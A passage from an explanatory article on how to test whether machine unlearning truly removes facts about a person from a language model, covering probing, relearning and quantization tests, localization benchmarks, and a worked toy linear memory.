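| Text | Picture | 82.6% → 71.0% | 80.8% → 68.9% | −0.3 points |
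| Text and pictures | Name | 85.1% → 62.9% | 82.3% → 69.8% | 9.7 points |
| Text and pictures | Picture | 82.6% → 45.2% | 80.8% → 66.1% | 22.7 points |

After text-only unlearning, the model lost an extra 20 points on the target facts when asked by name. When the question used a picture, it lost no more of the target facts than of the retained ones, so the whole loss on this route looks like general damage. Unlearning with pictures carried over better to questions with names. Liu and colleagues found this uneven transfer with all four of their unlearning methods.

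Rewording the questions made less difference than asking them in two steps or with pictures. After text-only unlearning, the model kept 59% of its original accuracy on direct questions, 68% on reworded ones, 76% on two-step questions and 86% on questions with pictures.

A picture gives the tester another route to what the model knows, but it can also contain clues to the answer. A photograph of a film star may suggest an approximate age or nationality, and a landmark may have its name written on it. To check for such clues in Marrow's case, the tester could ask the same questions about photographs of strangers who resemble her. If the model's answer is also Bergen for the strangers, its answer about Marrow is no evidence that it recognized her.

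### Samples and forced choices

A model may rank another answer first and still give the true one a fair probability. Qian and colleagues looked for such answers by sampling at random from the models' probable tokens. In Llama after NPO, sampling recovered 49% of the single-step answers the model had stopped giving and 59% of the multi-step ones. Repeating the important words in the question, which resembles giving a patient a hint, recovered 31% and 34%, respectively. In Qwen3-32B after gradient ascent, this repetition recovered 95% of the single-step answers.

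Sampling also gives luck more chances. If a tester counts a fact as recovered when any of k answers is right, and a guess is right with probability p, then

chance of a false recovery = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each guess has a 5% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 20 samples is right by luck is 64%. A better measure is how often the right answer appears among all the samples, compared with how often it appears when the tester asks about an invented person with a similar name and background.

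Forced choice is the closest equivalent to telling KC to guess. It gets around a trained refusal, and the score expected by chance is easy to calculate if the options are equally plausible. With 40 questions and four options each, a model with no information about the person would get about 10 right, and would get 16 or more right only 2.6% of the time.

A very low score can also be a sign of surviving knowledge. A model that guessed at random would get three or fewer right less than 0.5% of the time, so a model that does this badly is probably telling the right option apart from the others and avoiding it. NPO could produce this pattern because it trains the model against the true answers. A tester who looked only for scores above chance would record such a model as having forgotten everything.

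### Recalled or inferred?

The main objection to all of these tests is that the model may have inferred the answer from other knowledge. It could guess that the founder of a Norwegian instrument maker was born in Norway without ever having encountered Marrow. It might also work out facts about her from what it knows about her relatives, such as her brother Per.

A reference model would settle most such cases, because it could make the same inferences without having learned about Marrow. Without one, the tester can change the details in a question until they fit nobody. If the model also gives Bergen as the birthplace of the founder of "Westlight", an invented company, Bergen is just its usual guess. The tester can also favor facts that nothing else predicts, such as an exact date of birth. In a multiple-choice test, it helps to show the options without the description, since the model may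 tend to pick one of them whatever the question.

Whether an inferred answer counts against the removal depends on what was claimed. If the model tells people where Marrow was born, she may not care how it arrived at the answer. But an inferred answer doesn't by itself disprove a claim of erasure, because a model that had never been trained on her could infer it too.

### Reading the activations

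The last route is to examine the model's activations instead of its answers. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) examined the activations just before the output in image classifiers that had unlearned one class of picture. They trained ten reference models without that class and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similarly each pair of models represented pictures from that class. Pairs of reference models scored between about 0.78 and 0.84.

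Judged by accuracy, three of the seven unlearning methods looked almost perfect, scoring zero on the removed class and above 97% on the others. But their similarity to the reference models was 0.60, 0.52 and 0.09, and the original model, which had not unlearned anything, scored 0.58. All seven methods fell outside the range of the reference models.

So a classifier's outputs can match those of a model that never learned a class, even though it represents that class very differently inside. The difference alone doesn't prove that the information survived. The method that scored 0.09 produced a model much further from the reference models than the original was, which may mean it scrambled the representation. The experiments removed whole classes from small classifiers, so they are weak evidence about removing one person's facts from a language model.

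Researchers often look for a particular fact with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations. A probe might learn to predict birthplaces from the activations that people's names produce. If it predicts Bergen for Marrow after unlearning, her birthplace may still be in the model. But the probe may have learned the answer during its own training. If Marrow was one of its training examples, it could have memorized that her activations go with Bergen.

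The tester should therefore train the probe on other people and test it on Marrow. Even then, "Edda" might suggest a Nordic birthplace, so the tester should also try the probe on invented people with similar names. Training a second probe on shuffled birthplaces shows how much a probe of that size can memorize. The best comparison is again a reference model, with a new probe trained the same way on its activations. If that probe does equally well on Marrow, the information doesn't come from training on her.

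A single correct prediction could be luck, so the tester needs probes for many of the person's attributes. Even if those probes succeed, the model may not be able to use the information. The tester can check this more directly by injecting an activation and letting the model answer, as Yona and colleagues did with the neurons they studied.

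## Testing whether the facts return after the weights change

A fact may remain in the weights too weakly for any question or probe to find it. A tester can look for it by changing the weights slightly, usually through further training, and then asking the questions again. Psychologists have used a similar method on human memory since the nineteenth century.

### Savings

In the 1880s, the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorized lists of nonsense syllables and relearned them later. He measured how much he had retained by how much time he saved the second time. *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* gives the formula:

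savings = (time to learn − time to relearn) / time to learn

If a list took 20 minutes to learn and 10 to relearn, the savings are 0.5. They are 0 if relearning takes as long as learning did, and 1 if the person still knows the whole list. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, had one person spend 70 hours learning lists and relearning them after intervals ranging from 20 minutes to 31 days. The results were similar to Ebbinghaus’s.

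Savings can reveal memories that other tests miss. In later experiments, people were faster to relearn items they could neither recall nor recognize than to learn entirely new ones. But familiar material may be easier to learn even if the person has forgotten which items went together. Groninger and Groninger (1980) controlled for this in *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures*. Their subjects learned 20 pairs, each a number and a noun, and returned two to four weeks later. Some of the pairs they failed to retrieve were then kept the same for relearning, while others combined the old numbers and nouns in new ways. Any advantage for the unchanged pairs would have to come from memory of the pairing.

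Artificial networks show a related effect. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski damaged a network that had learned to link written words to meanings, then retrained it on most of the words. The network also improved on the words they left out. Hinton and David Plaut reported a similar result a year later in a network that had lost old associations by learning new ones.

The toy model described earlier, in which Edda Marrow's score is 2a + b and Ivar Lunde's is a + 2b, shows how this can happen. Suppose damage lowers both weights from 1 to 0.5, which lowers both scores from 3 to 1.5. Retraining on Lunde alone brings his score back to 3 by raising a to 0.8 and b to 1.1. Marrow's score rises to 2.7, although the training contained nothing about her.

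Training on Lunde would produce most of the 2.7 even in a model that had never learned about Marrow, so the score isn't all memory. If both weights start at zero and the model trains only on Lunde, it ends with a at 0.6, b at 1.2 and a score of 2.4 on Marrow.

### Comparing the gain with a reference model

Recovery tests on unlearned language models date from 2024, when several groups, including Deeb and Roger, brought back supposedly forgotten knowledge by training the models on other material. The stricter version of the test also requires a reference model.

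Suppose the original model knew 80 facts about Marrow. The tester sets aside 40 of them as test questions and trains the unlearned model on data that omit those 40. The data might consist of the other 40 facts, or of similar questions about other scientists. The reference model then gets exactly the same training, with the same examples in the same order and the same number of steps. Only the difference between the two gains counts as residue:

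residue = gain of the unlearned model − gain of the reference model

*When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) applies this measure to knowledge-graph embeddings, models that rank possible facts about how entities are related. There, the reference also regains some of the missing facts, because it can infer them from others. The same could happen here if the training data mention Marrow's mother and brother. Fazel and colleagues still found a large recovery after subtracting the reference's gain. On one graph, a recent unlearning method had pushed the forgotten facts nearly as low in the ranking as they were in the reference, but ordinary further training brought back about as much as the method had removed.

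The invented scores below show two possible results for Marrow.

| | Correct before | Correct after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| Unlearned model, case 1 | 5% | 60% | 55 points |
| Unlearned model, case 2 | 0% | 25% | 25 points |

In case 1, the residue is 40 points. A tester without the reference model would have reported 55.

In case 2, the formula gives a residue of 10 points, although both models end with the same score. The unlearning had pushed the model's score below that of a model that never knew Marrow, and the training may only have repaired that damage. The gap between the final scores is therefore worth reporting too. It is 35 points in case 1 and zero in case 2.

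Unlearning often pushes a model's score below the reference level. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, retrained a Llama model without some of the TOFU authors. Its answers about those authors still had an average overlap of 0.381 with the true ones, while gradient ascent lowered the overlap to zero. One question was which of an author's books most reflected his father's work as a radiologist. The retrained model repeated much of the question and made up a title, so its answer shared many words with the true one. A model that produces gibberish after gradient ascent could therefore gain a lot of overlap just by learning to write sentences again. A tester should score only the fact itself, here the title.

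Without a reference model, a partial substitute is to ask the unlearned model about an invented scientist whose facts are about as easy to guess as Marrow's. If the score on the invented scientist also rises after the training, the training has improved the model's guesses. This control can't show what a reference model would infer from facts about Marrow's real relatives, so it works best with facts that can't be inferred from other facts.

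### Why the wording of the training data matters

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that how easily forgotten facts about a person return after further training depends more on the form of the questions than on whether the training covers other facts about the same person.

They made a Llama model with 7 billion weights unlearn 10 TOFU authors. The test questions described an author, usually by place and date of birth, and asked for the full name. The researchers then compared two kinds of further training. One used all the other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born or what they wrote. The other used questions that asked for the names of different authors, whom the model had not unlearned. To measure how similar two sentences were, they counted the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other:

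similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer sentence

The name questions about different authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the other questions about the same authors.

After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on other facts about the forgotten authors brought back none of their names, but training on the names of different authors brought forgotten names back within a few steps. After another unlearning method, SCRUB, training on different authors' names could bring back all of the forgotten ones. The reference model scored 0% with both kinds of training at every reported point, up to 47 steps. The recovered names must therefore have come from something the unlearning had left behind.

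Yoon and colleagues explain this by dividing each answer into standard phrasing, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name itself. As unlearning continued, the prediction error rose more for the phrasing than for the name. Training on the same phrasing with different names restored the phrasing and also brought back the forgotten names, so much of what looked like forgetting was the loss of a sentence pattern.

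Their remedy is to reword the forget set in many ways before unlearning. After 50 steps of unlearning with the reworded questions, training on name questions in the original style did not bring anything back. But those training questions had a similarity of only 0.22 to the reworded forget set, about the same as in the training that failed earlier. A fair test of this model would also include name questions about other authors in the new wordings.

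The amount of training also matters. An earlier benchmark concluded that text on a closely related topic restores the most knowledge, but it compared training sets of different sizes after one pass, so the larger sets got more training steps. Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps, tested the model after each step and reported its highest score. The advantage of related text largely disappeared. For a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much as passages about Harry. The highest of several scores is partly luck, so a tester who uses this method should compare it with the reference model's highest score.

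### Networks whose contents are visible

In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied recovery in two-layer networks small enough for the researchers to see what the weights contained. The networks learned logical formulas such as "(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)". Each bracketed clause stands for a fact, and the first layer's weights show which variables belong to the same clause.

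The researchers used three methods to erase one clause from each network while preserving its ability to recognize the others. The first was gradient ascent. The second, the task vector method, trains a copy of the network further on the target clause, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. The third, distillation, trains a new network to imitate the old one, using only data without the target clause.

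They then trained the altered networks for up to 60 epochs (passes through the data). The table shows the median number of epochs before a network again recognized 80% of the cases that met the erased clause.

| Erased by | Trained on the erased clause | Trained on all clauses | Trained on the other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (46% of networks recovered) |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (83% recovered) |
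| Distillation | 17 | None recovered | None recovered |

Training on the other clauses often restored the erased one, although the data contained no examples of it. This happened because, after gradient ascent or the task vector method, the weights still pointed in almost the same direction as before. Their cosine distance from the original weights was at most 0.017, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means no relation.

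Kodama and colleagues checked whether random drift could have restored the clause, since there was so little to undo. They compared how the weights moved during recovery with how they had moved during erasure. After the task vector method, on average 91% to 100% of the movement lay along the line of the erasure, and the results for gradient ascent were similar. Random drift would rarely follow that line, so further training was reversing the erasure.

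The distilled networks had nearly unrelated weights, with a cosine distance of about 1. They can serve as a rough reference because they trained only on data without the target clause. They took 17 epochs to learn that clause from its own examples, while the networks altered by gradient ascent took 7. The savings are therefore (17 − 7) / 17, or 0.59, for gradient ascent, compared with 0.41 for the task vector method. These results show that a network can fail to recognize something that is still plainly visible in its weights, though networks this small can't show how often the same thing happens in a language model.

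### Predicting which models will recover

Running a recovery test on every unlearned model would be slow. Song, Liu and colleagues tried to predict the test's result from a model's activations, before any further training (*Measure, Don't Optimize*, August 2026).

The J-Access measure uses questions that point to a forgotten author without giving the answer. It translates activations from the middle and later layers into tokens, using an estimate of what the remaining layers would do with them. It then checks whether any part of the author's name is among the ten highest-ranked tokens. It counts only questions where the model doesn't produce the name. Scores are scaled so that the reference model gets 0 and the original model gets 1.

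Song and colleagues applied the measure to 398 public models that had unlearned TOFU authors by one of eight methods. The median score was 0.69, and 85% of the models gave more access to the names than the reference model did.

In recovery tests, some of these models were trained on questions about some of the forgotten authors and tested on the others. The reference model received the same training. Models with higher J-Access scores needed fewer steps for the average probability of the true answers to reach half its original level (rank correlation −0.70). The score correlated more weakly, at 0.35, with the number of facts that returned beyond those that returned in the reference model. That correlation was only 0.18 among models that had met the usual standard for forgetting, so the score is least informative for the models developers are most likely to release.

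J-Access also could not predict which facts would return. When a fact that returned was paired with one that didn't, the returning fact scored higher 50.4% of the time, which is about chance. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a route shared by many facts, and that training on a few of them reopens it for the rest. Which facts return would then depend mostly on the new training. A high score would be a warning about the model as a whole, but Marrow could not use it to judge whether her birthplace was likely to return.

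The researchers also tried penalizing high J-Access scores during training. With the strongest penalty, the score was 0.55 rather than 0.67, but 39% of the facts returned after further training, compared with 28% without the penalty. The penalty made the facts harder to detect with this measure without removing them. If a developer has used a measure as a training target, a good score on it is no longer independent evidence of removal.

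### Rounding the weights

Facts can also return without any further training. Many developers quantize a model before release, rounding its weights to save memory. Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which quantizing a model to a few bits restored much of the forgotten knowledge, because the rounding erased the small weight changes that unlearning had made.

With 4 bits, each weight can take one of only 16 values. Suppose these run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, and unlearning has changed a weight from 0.312 to 0.313. Both numbers round to 0.3, so the change disappears. If the weights are spread evenly between the steps, a change of 0.001 alters the rounded value of only about one weight in a hundred. After rounding, the unlearned and original models may therefore be almost the same.

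Zhang and colleagues, who reported this effect, also proposed a way to counter it. Their method unlearns with a larger learning rate, so that the changes are large enough to survive rounding, but changes only the weights most involved in the forget set, so that the rest of the model stays intact. They reported less recovery after quantization with this method.

Quantization rounds the model's weights without adding any information about Marrow. A fact that returns after quantization is therefore stronger evidence that the model still held it than a fact that returns after further training. It still isn't conclusive, because rounding also turns some wrong answers into right ones, as in the quantization experiment described earlier. The tester should therefore round the reference model in the same way, or check how many new correct answers appear for matched control people.

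Some removals are even easier to reverse. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) leave all the original weights unchanged and train only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's calculations, so unlearning on TOFU takes about 88 seconds, compared with 305 to 983 seconds for six other methods. But if a developer distributes the adapter as a separate file, anyone can run the model without it and get every fact back. A claim of erasure would be false for that release, however well the combined model performed in tests.

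### When nothing returns

A recovery test may find nothing because it used the wrong training. If Yoon and colleagues had trained only on other facts about the forgotten authors, they would have seen no recovery after 50 steps of gradient-ascent unlearning and might have concluded that the names were gone. The choice of weights to train can matter too. After unlearning that updated all the weights, training a LoRA adapter brought names back faster than training the whole model, although the adapter's learning rate was also 50 times higher.

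Testers who report a negative result therefore need to describe what they tried, including the data, the number of steps, the learning rate and the weights they trained. The number of test questions also limits what the result can show. If none of 40 randomly chosen facts about Marrow returns, the 95% upper limit on the share that would return under the same training is still about 7%.

It also helps to run the same procedure on a model that is sure to contain the facts, such as a copy of the original trained only to answer "I don't know" to questions about Marrow. If nothing returns there either, the procedure is too weak. Song and colleagues did a similar check by comparing models in which a separate test, based on swapping activations, had found either shallow or deep removal. Their recovery procedure brought back 80% and 70% of the facts in two groups with shallow removal, but 2.5% and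 none in the corresponding groups with deep removal. Since the procedure could bring facts back, the low figures are evidence of more thorough removal in those models.

Even so, a model can resist a retraining procedure that works on other models and still have the fact. The distilled networks did not recover the erased clause even when they trained on examples of every clause, including that one. A network that doesn't learn a fact from data containing it may also fail to recover a fact it still has. A developer could produce this resistance on purpose by making the weights respond slowly to certain kinds of training.

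Lu and colleagues report that their unlearning method prevents a model from quickly relearning the forget set, and they treat this as evidence of genuine unlearning. But a reference model that never learned about the forgotten people could learn about them at an ordinary pace. If the unlearned model takes about as long, that is consistent with erasure. If it takes much longer, the method has done something other than make the model ignorant again, and the facts may still be there.

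## Checking whether the edit changed the weights that store the facts

In a recovery test, we infer what a model still holds from how it responds to more training. It would be more direct to compare the weights before and after the removal and check whether the ones that stored the facts about Edda Marrow have changed. The model's answers can't show this, because a copy in which only the name neuron was disabled might fail every question about her, just as a copy without the facts would.

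To check the weights, though, the tester has to know which ones held the facts. An attribution method can estimate this by ranking parts of a model by how much they seem to contribute to an answer. Suppose the method assigns Marrow's birthplace to layer 6 when it is really in layer 15. A developer using the method edits layer 6, and a tester using the same method wrongly concludes that the edit hit the right place. A correct edit to layer 15 would have failed the check. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, call this approach circular. It measures agreement with the attribution method, and there is no independent record to show whether the method is correct.

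### Planting facts in chosen weights

LACUNA, which appeared in July 2026, creates such a record by deciding where the facts will go before the model learns them. Boglioni and colleagues built it in five steps:

1. They took 1,200 invented people, each with details such as an email address, a birth city, a phone number and a driver's license number, and divided them into six groups.
2. They gave each group its own 5% of the maskable weights, picked at random one weight at a time. The maskable weights are all those outside the input embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens), the normalization layers and the last two blocks of layers.
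3. They continued the training of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on a mixture of ordinary text and text about the invented people. Ordinary text could change any weight. Text about a person could change only the weights of that person's group.
4. They taught the models to answer questions by training only the last two blocks, which held none of the planted details.
5. They kept the people whose details the model could now state. For each of the four kinds of detail, they chose 100 people to forget from three of the groups and 100 to retain from the other three.

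The details to be forgotten were therefore in a known 15% of the maskable weights. After unlearning, the researchers gave every weight a number for how much it had changed, and calculated

localization score = chance that a random weight from the forget groups has a higher number than a random weight from elsewhere

Chance would produce a score of 0.5, and 1.0 means that every weight in the forget groups changed more than every weight outside them. If two weights inside changed by 5 and 3 and two outside changed by 4 and 1, the inside weight changed more in three of the four inside-outside pairs, so the score is 0.75. Boglioni and colleagues also tried other measures, such as how far each change reversed the earlier change that had planted the details, and used each method's best result.

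They tested three existing methods. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO, AlphaEdit rewrites weights in the early and middle layers, and MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to train. For comparison, they built OracleGrad, which applies gradient difference but changes only the weights of the forget groups. The table shows the results for email addresses in the smaller model. The middle columns give the share of each answer's tokens that the model still predicted correctly.

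| Method | Forget set | Retain set | Localization score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | 0.915 |

SimNPO removed most of the forget-set answers and kept all the others, but it changed the weights that held the forgotten addresses barely more than it changed other weights. No existing method scored above 0.516 for any kind of detail in either model.

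OracleGrad was allowed to change only the weights that store the facts, so its high score was expected and is less informative than what happened to the model afterward. Boglioni and colleagues trained each unlearned model on details it had already learned about other invented people, who were in neither set. They then asked for each forgotten detail 200 times and counted a person as leaked if the model gave the right answer even once. AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many people's email addresses, SimNPO leaked fewer and OracleGrad leaked the fewest. They conclude that precise targeting is linked to real erasure.

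### What LACUNA's comparisons leave open

That link did not hold for every kind of detail. With phone numbers and driver's license numbers, SimNPO resisted the recovery test as well as OracleGrad did, although their localization scores were as far apart as before. Either a method can prevent recovery without changing the right weights, or the test was too weak to recover the numbers. With email addresses, the test may overstate recovery. Part of an address often follows from the person's name, so some of the leaks in 200 attempts may have been guesses. Running the same test on a reference model never trained on these people's data would have shown how many.

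OracleGrad also differs from SimNPO in both its training objective and the weights it changes. To separate the effects of these differences, the researchers would have needed to run gradient difference on an equally large random set of weights outside the forget groups. They don't report this control, which serves the same purpose as ablating random neurons in a study of single neurons.

The choice of what to retain is a more serious weakness for testing dissociation, because the forget and retain sets always contained different kinds of detail, such as driver's license numbers to forget and email addresses to keep. Boglioni and colleagues chose this arrangement because some methods had performed poorly in early trials when both sets contained the same kind. A model that had stopped giving anyone's license number could therefore pass. A clinician would make the same mistake by testing knowledge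 of people with photographs and knowledge of objects with words. A fair test would remove some people's email addresses, check that the model still knew other people's, and then repeat the test with the two groups swapped. LACUNA's six groups would make this test easy to run.

Even then, it would be a test of groups. About 200 people share each 5% of the weights, so LACUNA's record shows where a group's details are but not where one person's are. If Marrow were in one of these groups, a method that destroyed her details and everyone else's in the group could still get a perfect localization score. The people to be retained never share weights with the people to be forgotten, so the test omits the overlap that makes removing one person difficult.

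Planted storage may also differ from what ordinary training produces, because ordinary training lets every document change every weight. When Boglioni and colleagues gave each group only 1% or 2% of the weights, neither model memorized enough to be usable, and at 5% the models still memorized less than they did without masks. Because the weights are scattered at random, every layer and module contains nearly the same share of forget-group weights, so AlphaEdit and MemFlex could not have raised their scores by choosing better modules. If ordinary training gathers a person's facts in particular layers or neurons, LACUNA's scores understate how well methods that look for such places work. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) argues more generally that how localized a removal is depends on the model and how the knowledge is spread through it, as well as on the method.

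The masks also leave out the input embeddings, which may store some of a model's knowledge. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, edited two models to remove 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter and World War II, and then trained the models on a few paragraphs about each concept. After this training, a Llama model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions returned to between 70% and 76% with earlier methods that edited only the MLPs, but reached only 35% with the best method that also edited the embeddings of related tokens. Guessing would give 25%. A check that covers only the MLPs could therefore miss some of the remaining knowledge.

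### Evidence that a fact's location is a poor guide to editing

LACUNA's conclusion seems to contradict earlier work, which found that knowing where a fact was stored did not help in changing it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly. They located each fact by causal tracing. This method adds noise to the subject's name until the model no longer gives the answer, then restores the original activations in a few neighboring layers and measures how much of the answer's probability comes back. They then used the editing method ROME to replace each fact with a false one, editing one layer at a time.

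Edits did not succeed most at the layers where tracing found the strongest effect, as they should have if editing works best where the fact is stored. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Tracing may have had little left to explain partly because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But tracing also added little with other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact without replacing it. In those tests, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

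Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do, so an edit at one layer can override information that the model adds at another. If so, a successful edit isn't evidence that the fact was stored at the edited layer. Another possible explanation is that causal tracing pointed to the wrong places, because it follows information through the activations, which don't necessarily show which weights supplied it.

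In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025), a year before LACUNA, Lee, Hwang and colleagues ruled out that explanation for unlearning by planting the facts in weights they had chosen. They first trained a model on 90% of the TOFU questions. Next, they picked a random 10% of the vectors that MLP neurons add to the residual stream, and taught the model the remaining questions by changing only those vectors. They then made the model unlearn these questions, once by changing the same 10% of vectors and once by changing a different random 10%.

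Lee and colleagues ran the control that LACUNA lacks, comparing unlearning that changed the right vectors with unlearning that changed the others, and found no clear difference. They tried four unlearning methods on two models, with five seeds each, and scored each run by the area under a curve of forgetting against retention, on a scale from 0 to 1. With NPO on a Llama model, the average was 0.619 for the right vectors and 0.625 for the others. Across all eight comparisons, the averages never differed by more than 0.007, and no p-value was below 0.3. When they then trained the MLPs directly to imitate those of the model that had never seen the forgotten questions, changing the wrong vectors still worked about as well as changing the right ones.

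Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, reached a similar result with a different design. They planted facts in either a Qwen model's own weights or a LoRA adapter, and their locating method identified the right site in 17 of 18 pairs. They applied NPO at each site. For 35 of 36 targets, editing the adapter gave the better balance between forgetting and damage, whether or not the adapter held the fact. Editing the site that held the fact worked better for only 17 of the 36, about the number expected by chance.

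They also ran ten ways of choosing weights on LACUNA's larger model. Random choice came last with SimNPO and second to last with NPO, so most of the locating methods helped. But all ten chose whole columns of weights, and LACUNA spreads the planted details almost evenly over the columns, so the better methods are very unlikely to have found columns that held more of the details. They may instead have found columns where a change had more effect on the answers. The best method with NPO was eighth with SimNPO, which suggests that the right place to edit depends on the edit.

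### Traces that ordinary training leaves

LACUNA and Lee and colleagues relied on planted facts. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked for traces of concepts that two models had learned in ordinary training. Each MLP neuron adds a vector to the stream, and multiplying that vector by the model's output weights shows which tokens the neuron makes more likely. For one neuron, the top tokens might include pieces of "Harry," "Potter" and "Hogwarts." The researchers had GPT-4 score how clearly each list of tokens expressed a single concept, then reviewed the highest-scoring lists by hand.

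A clear list of tokens doesn't show that the model uses the vector, so the researchers added random noise to each candidate vector. They kept a vector only if the noise substantially changed the model's answers about its concept while answers about five other concepts stayed similar. This is a single dissociation. It makes the check less circular because the noise test could have contradicted the first step, and it rejected 19% of the candidates in one model and 27% in the other. This left 285 concept vectors.

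Hong and colleagues then unlearned the concepts and compared each vector's top 200 tokens before and after. They measured the overlap as the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on either. The overlap was between 0.96 and 0.99 for gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO. An overlap of 0.98 means about 198 of the 200 tokens were the same. These methods made the answers about the concepts much worse but barely changed the traces of them.

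When the researchers damaged the concept vector directly, the overlap fell below 0.06. In the Llama model, answers about the concept then had a similarity of 0.53 to the original answers, compared with 0.95 for answers about other concepts. After gradient difference, the figures were 0.13 and 0.24, so that method removed more of the target knowledge, but also nearly as much of everything else. Damaging the one vector was far more selective, but it left much of the knowledge in place, presumably in other weights.

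The researchers also found that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, raised the activation of the concept vectors in unlearned models. They take this as a sign that the prompts reach knowledge that unlearning had only suppressed. But the same prompts raised the activation by a similar amount in the original model, so the effect isn't specific to reversing unlearning.

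Hong and colleagues describe changing these vectors as necessary but not sufficient for unlearning. An unchanged concept vector is therefore strong evidence against a claim of erasure, but a changed one shows only that this trace has gone, since others may remain in the MLPs, the attention layers or the embeddings. The check also requires the model to have a clear vector for the person. The researchers selected concepts that had one, and they note that a model may hold rarer knowledge in subtler ways, so it may well have none for a hydrologist like Marrow.

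### Whether the results conflict

Most of these results measure different things. Hase, Lee, Qian and their colleagues measured how well edits at different places changed a model's answers, and found that where a fact was stored hardly predicted where an edit would work best. The localization scores in LACUNA and the token lists of Hong and colleagues measure whether an edit reached the stored information, and most edits did not. The first finding helps explain the second. If changes to other weights can stop a model from giving an answer just as well, training that rewards the model only for not giving that answer does nothing to direct changes to the weights that hold the fact.

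Results conflict on whether editing the right weights improves removal. Boglioni and colleagues credit precise targeting for OracleGrad's results, including its good balance between forgetting and retention. Lee and colleagues found no such benefit when they kept the method and the number of weights the same, which suggests that OracleGrad's advantage on that measure comes from something else, perhaps its objective. But they did not test whether the removed facts could be recovered, which is where location would be most likely to matter. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) gives a reason to expect this. If an edit blocks only the step that extracts an attribute, the attribute is still in the stream and someone may find another way to extract it, so it should be safer to edit the earlier step where the model looks the fact up.

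The missing experiment would combine the two designs. Using LACUNA's published models and masks, researchers could apply one unlearning method to two copies of a model, editing the weights of the forget groups in the first and an equal number of other weights in the second. They would adjust both copies until they had forgotten the same amount, then give both the same further training. If the details came back more readily in the second copy, the localization score would be measuring something that matters for erasure. If they came back equally often in both, a high score would be little reason to trust a removal.

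## When distributed storage makes removal unverifiable

Distributed storage limits what any of these tests can show. A memory with only six weights can demonstrate why, and a reader can work out all of its answers by hand.

### A memory with six weights

The memory is linear, which means that it answers questions by multiplication and addition alone. Each question is a vector called a key, and each answer is another vector. To store "when asked k, answer v", we add a table of numbers, vkᵀ, to the weights. Each entry in this table is one number from v times one number from k. The memory stores three items:

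W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₁k₁′ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ

Here v₁ stands for everything the memory returns about Edda Marrow. Its keys are her name (k₁) and a description such as "the founder of Northlight" (k₁′). Ivar Lunde's key is k₂, and the memory returns v₂ for it.

When we ask a question, the memory returns every stored answer, each multiplied by the overlap between the question and that answer's key. To find the overlap of two keys, we multiply their matching numbers and add up the results. All three keys have length 1, so each overlaps itself by 1. Marrow's name overlaps her description by 0.3 and Lunde's name by 0.3, while her description and Lunde's name don't overlap. The following vectors meet these conditions:

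k₁ = (0.3, 0.3, 0.906), k₁′ = (1, 0, 0), k₂ = (0, 1, 0), v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1)

The weights are then 1.3, 0.3 and 0.906 in the top row and 0, 1 and 0 in the bottom row. To silence Marrow's name, a developer subtracts the answer it currently gets:

new W = W − (Wk₁)k₁ᵀ

| Question | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Marrow's name | 1.3v₁ + 0.3v₂ | Nothing |
| Marrow's description | 1.3v₁ | 0.91v₁ − 0.09v₂ |
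| Lunde's name | 0.3v₁ + v₂ | −0.09v₁ + 0.91v₂ |

Marrow's name now returns nothing, but her description still returns 0.91 of v₁, which is 70% of the original 1.3. ShadowBench found something similar in a real model, which still answered many questions that described Elon Musk without naming him. The edit also damaged the memory of Lunde, whose signal fell from 1 to 0.91. All six weights changed, so a tester who checked only that the weights had changed would have found nothing wrong.

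The two kinds of damage follow different rules. If the description overlaps Marrow's name by a, it keeps a fraction 1 − a of its original answer, so a description with no overlap would be unaffected. If Lunde's name overlaps Marrow's by b, his own signal loses b².

Suppose a tester asks several questions and gets silence every time. If a direction r has no overlap with any of the tested keys, adding urᵀ to the weights changes none of the tested answers, whatever answer u is, because the memory multiplies u by an overlap of zero each time. An empty memory and one that returns u in full when queried with r would both pass the test, so silence on the tested questions is not evidence of silence in untested directions.

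One way to verify removal is to ask enough independent questions to determine all the weights. This takes three questions if the keys have three numbers each, and 1,024 if they have 1,024, a typical length in a small language model.

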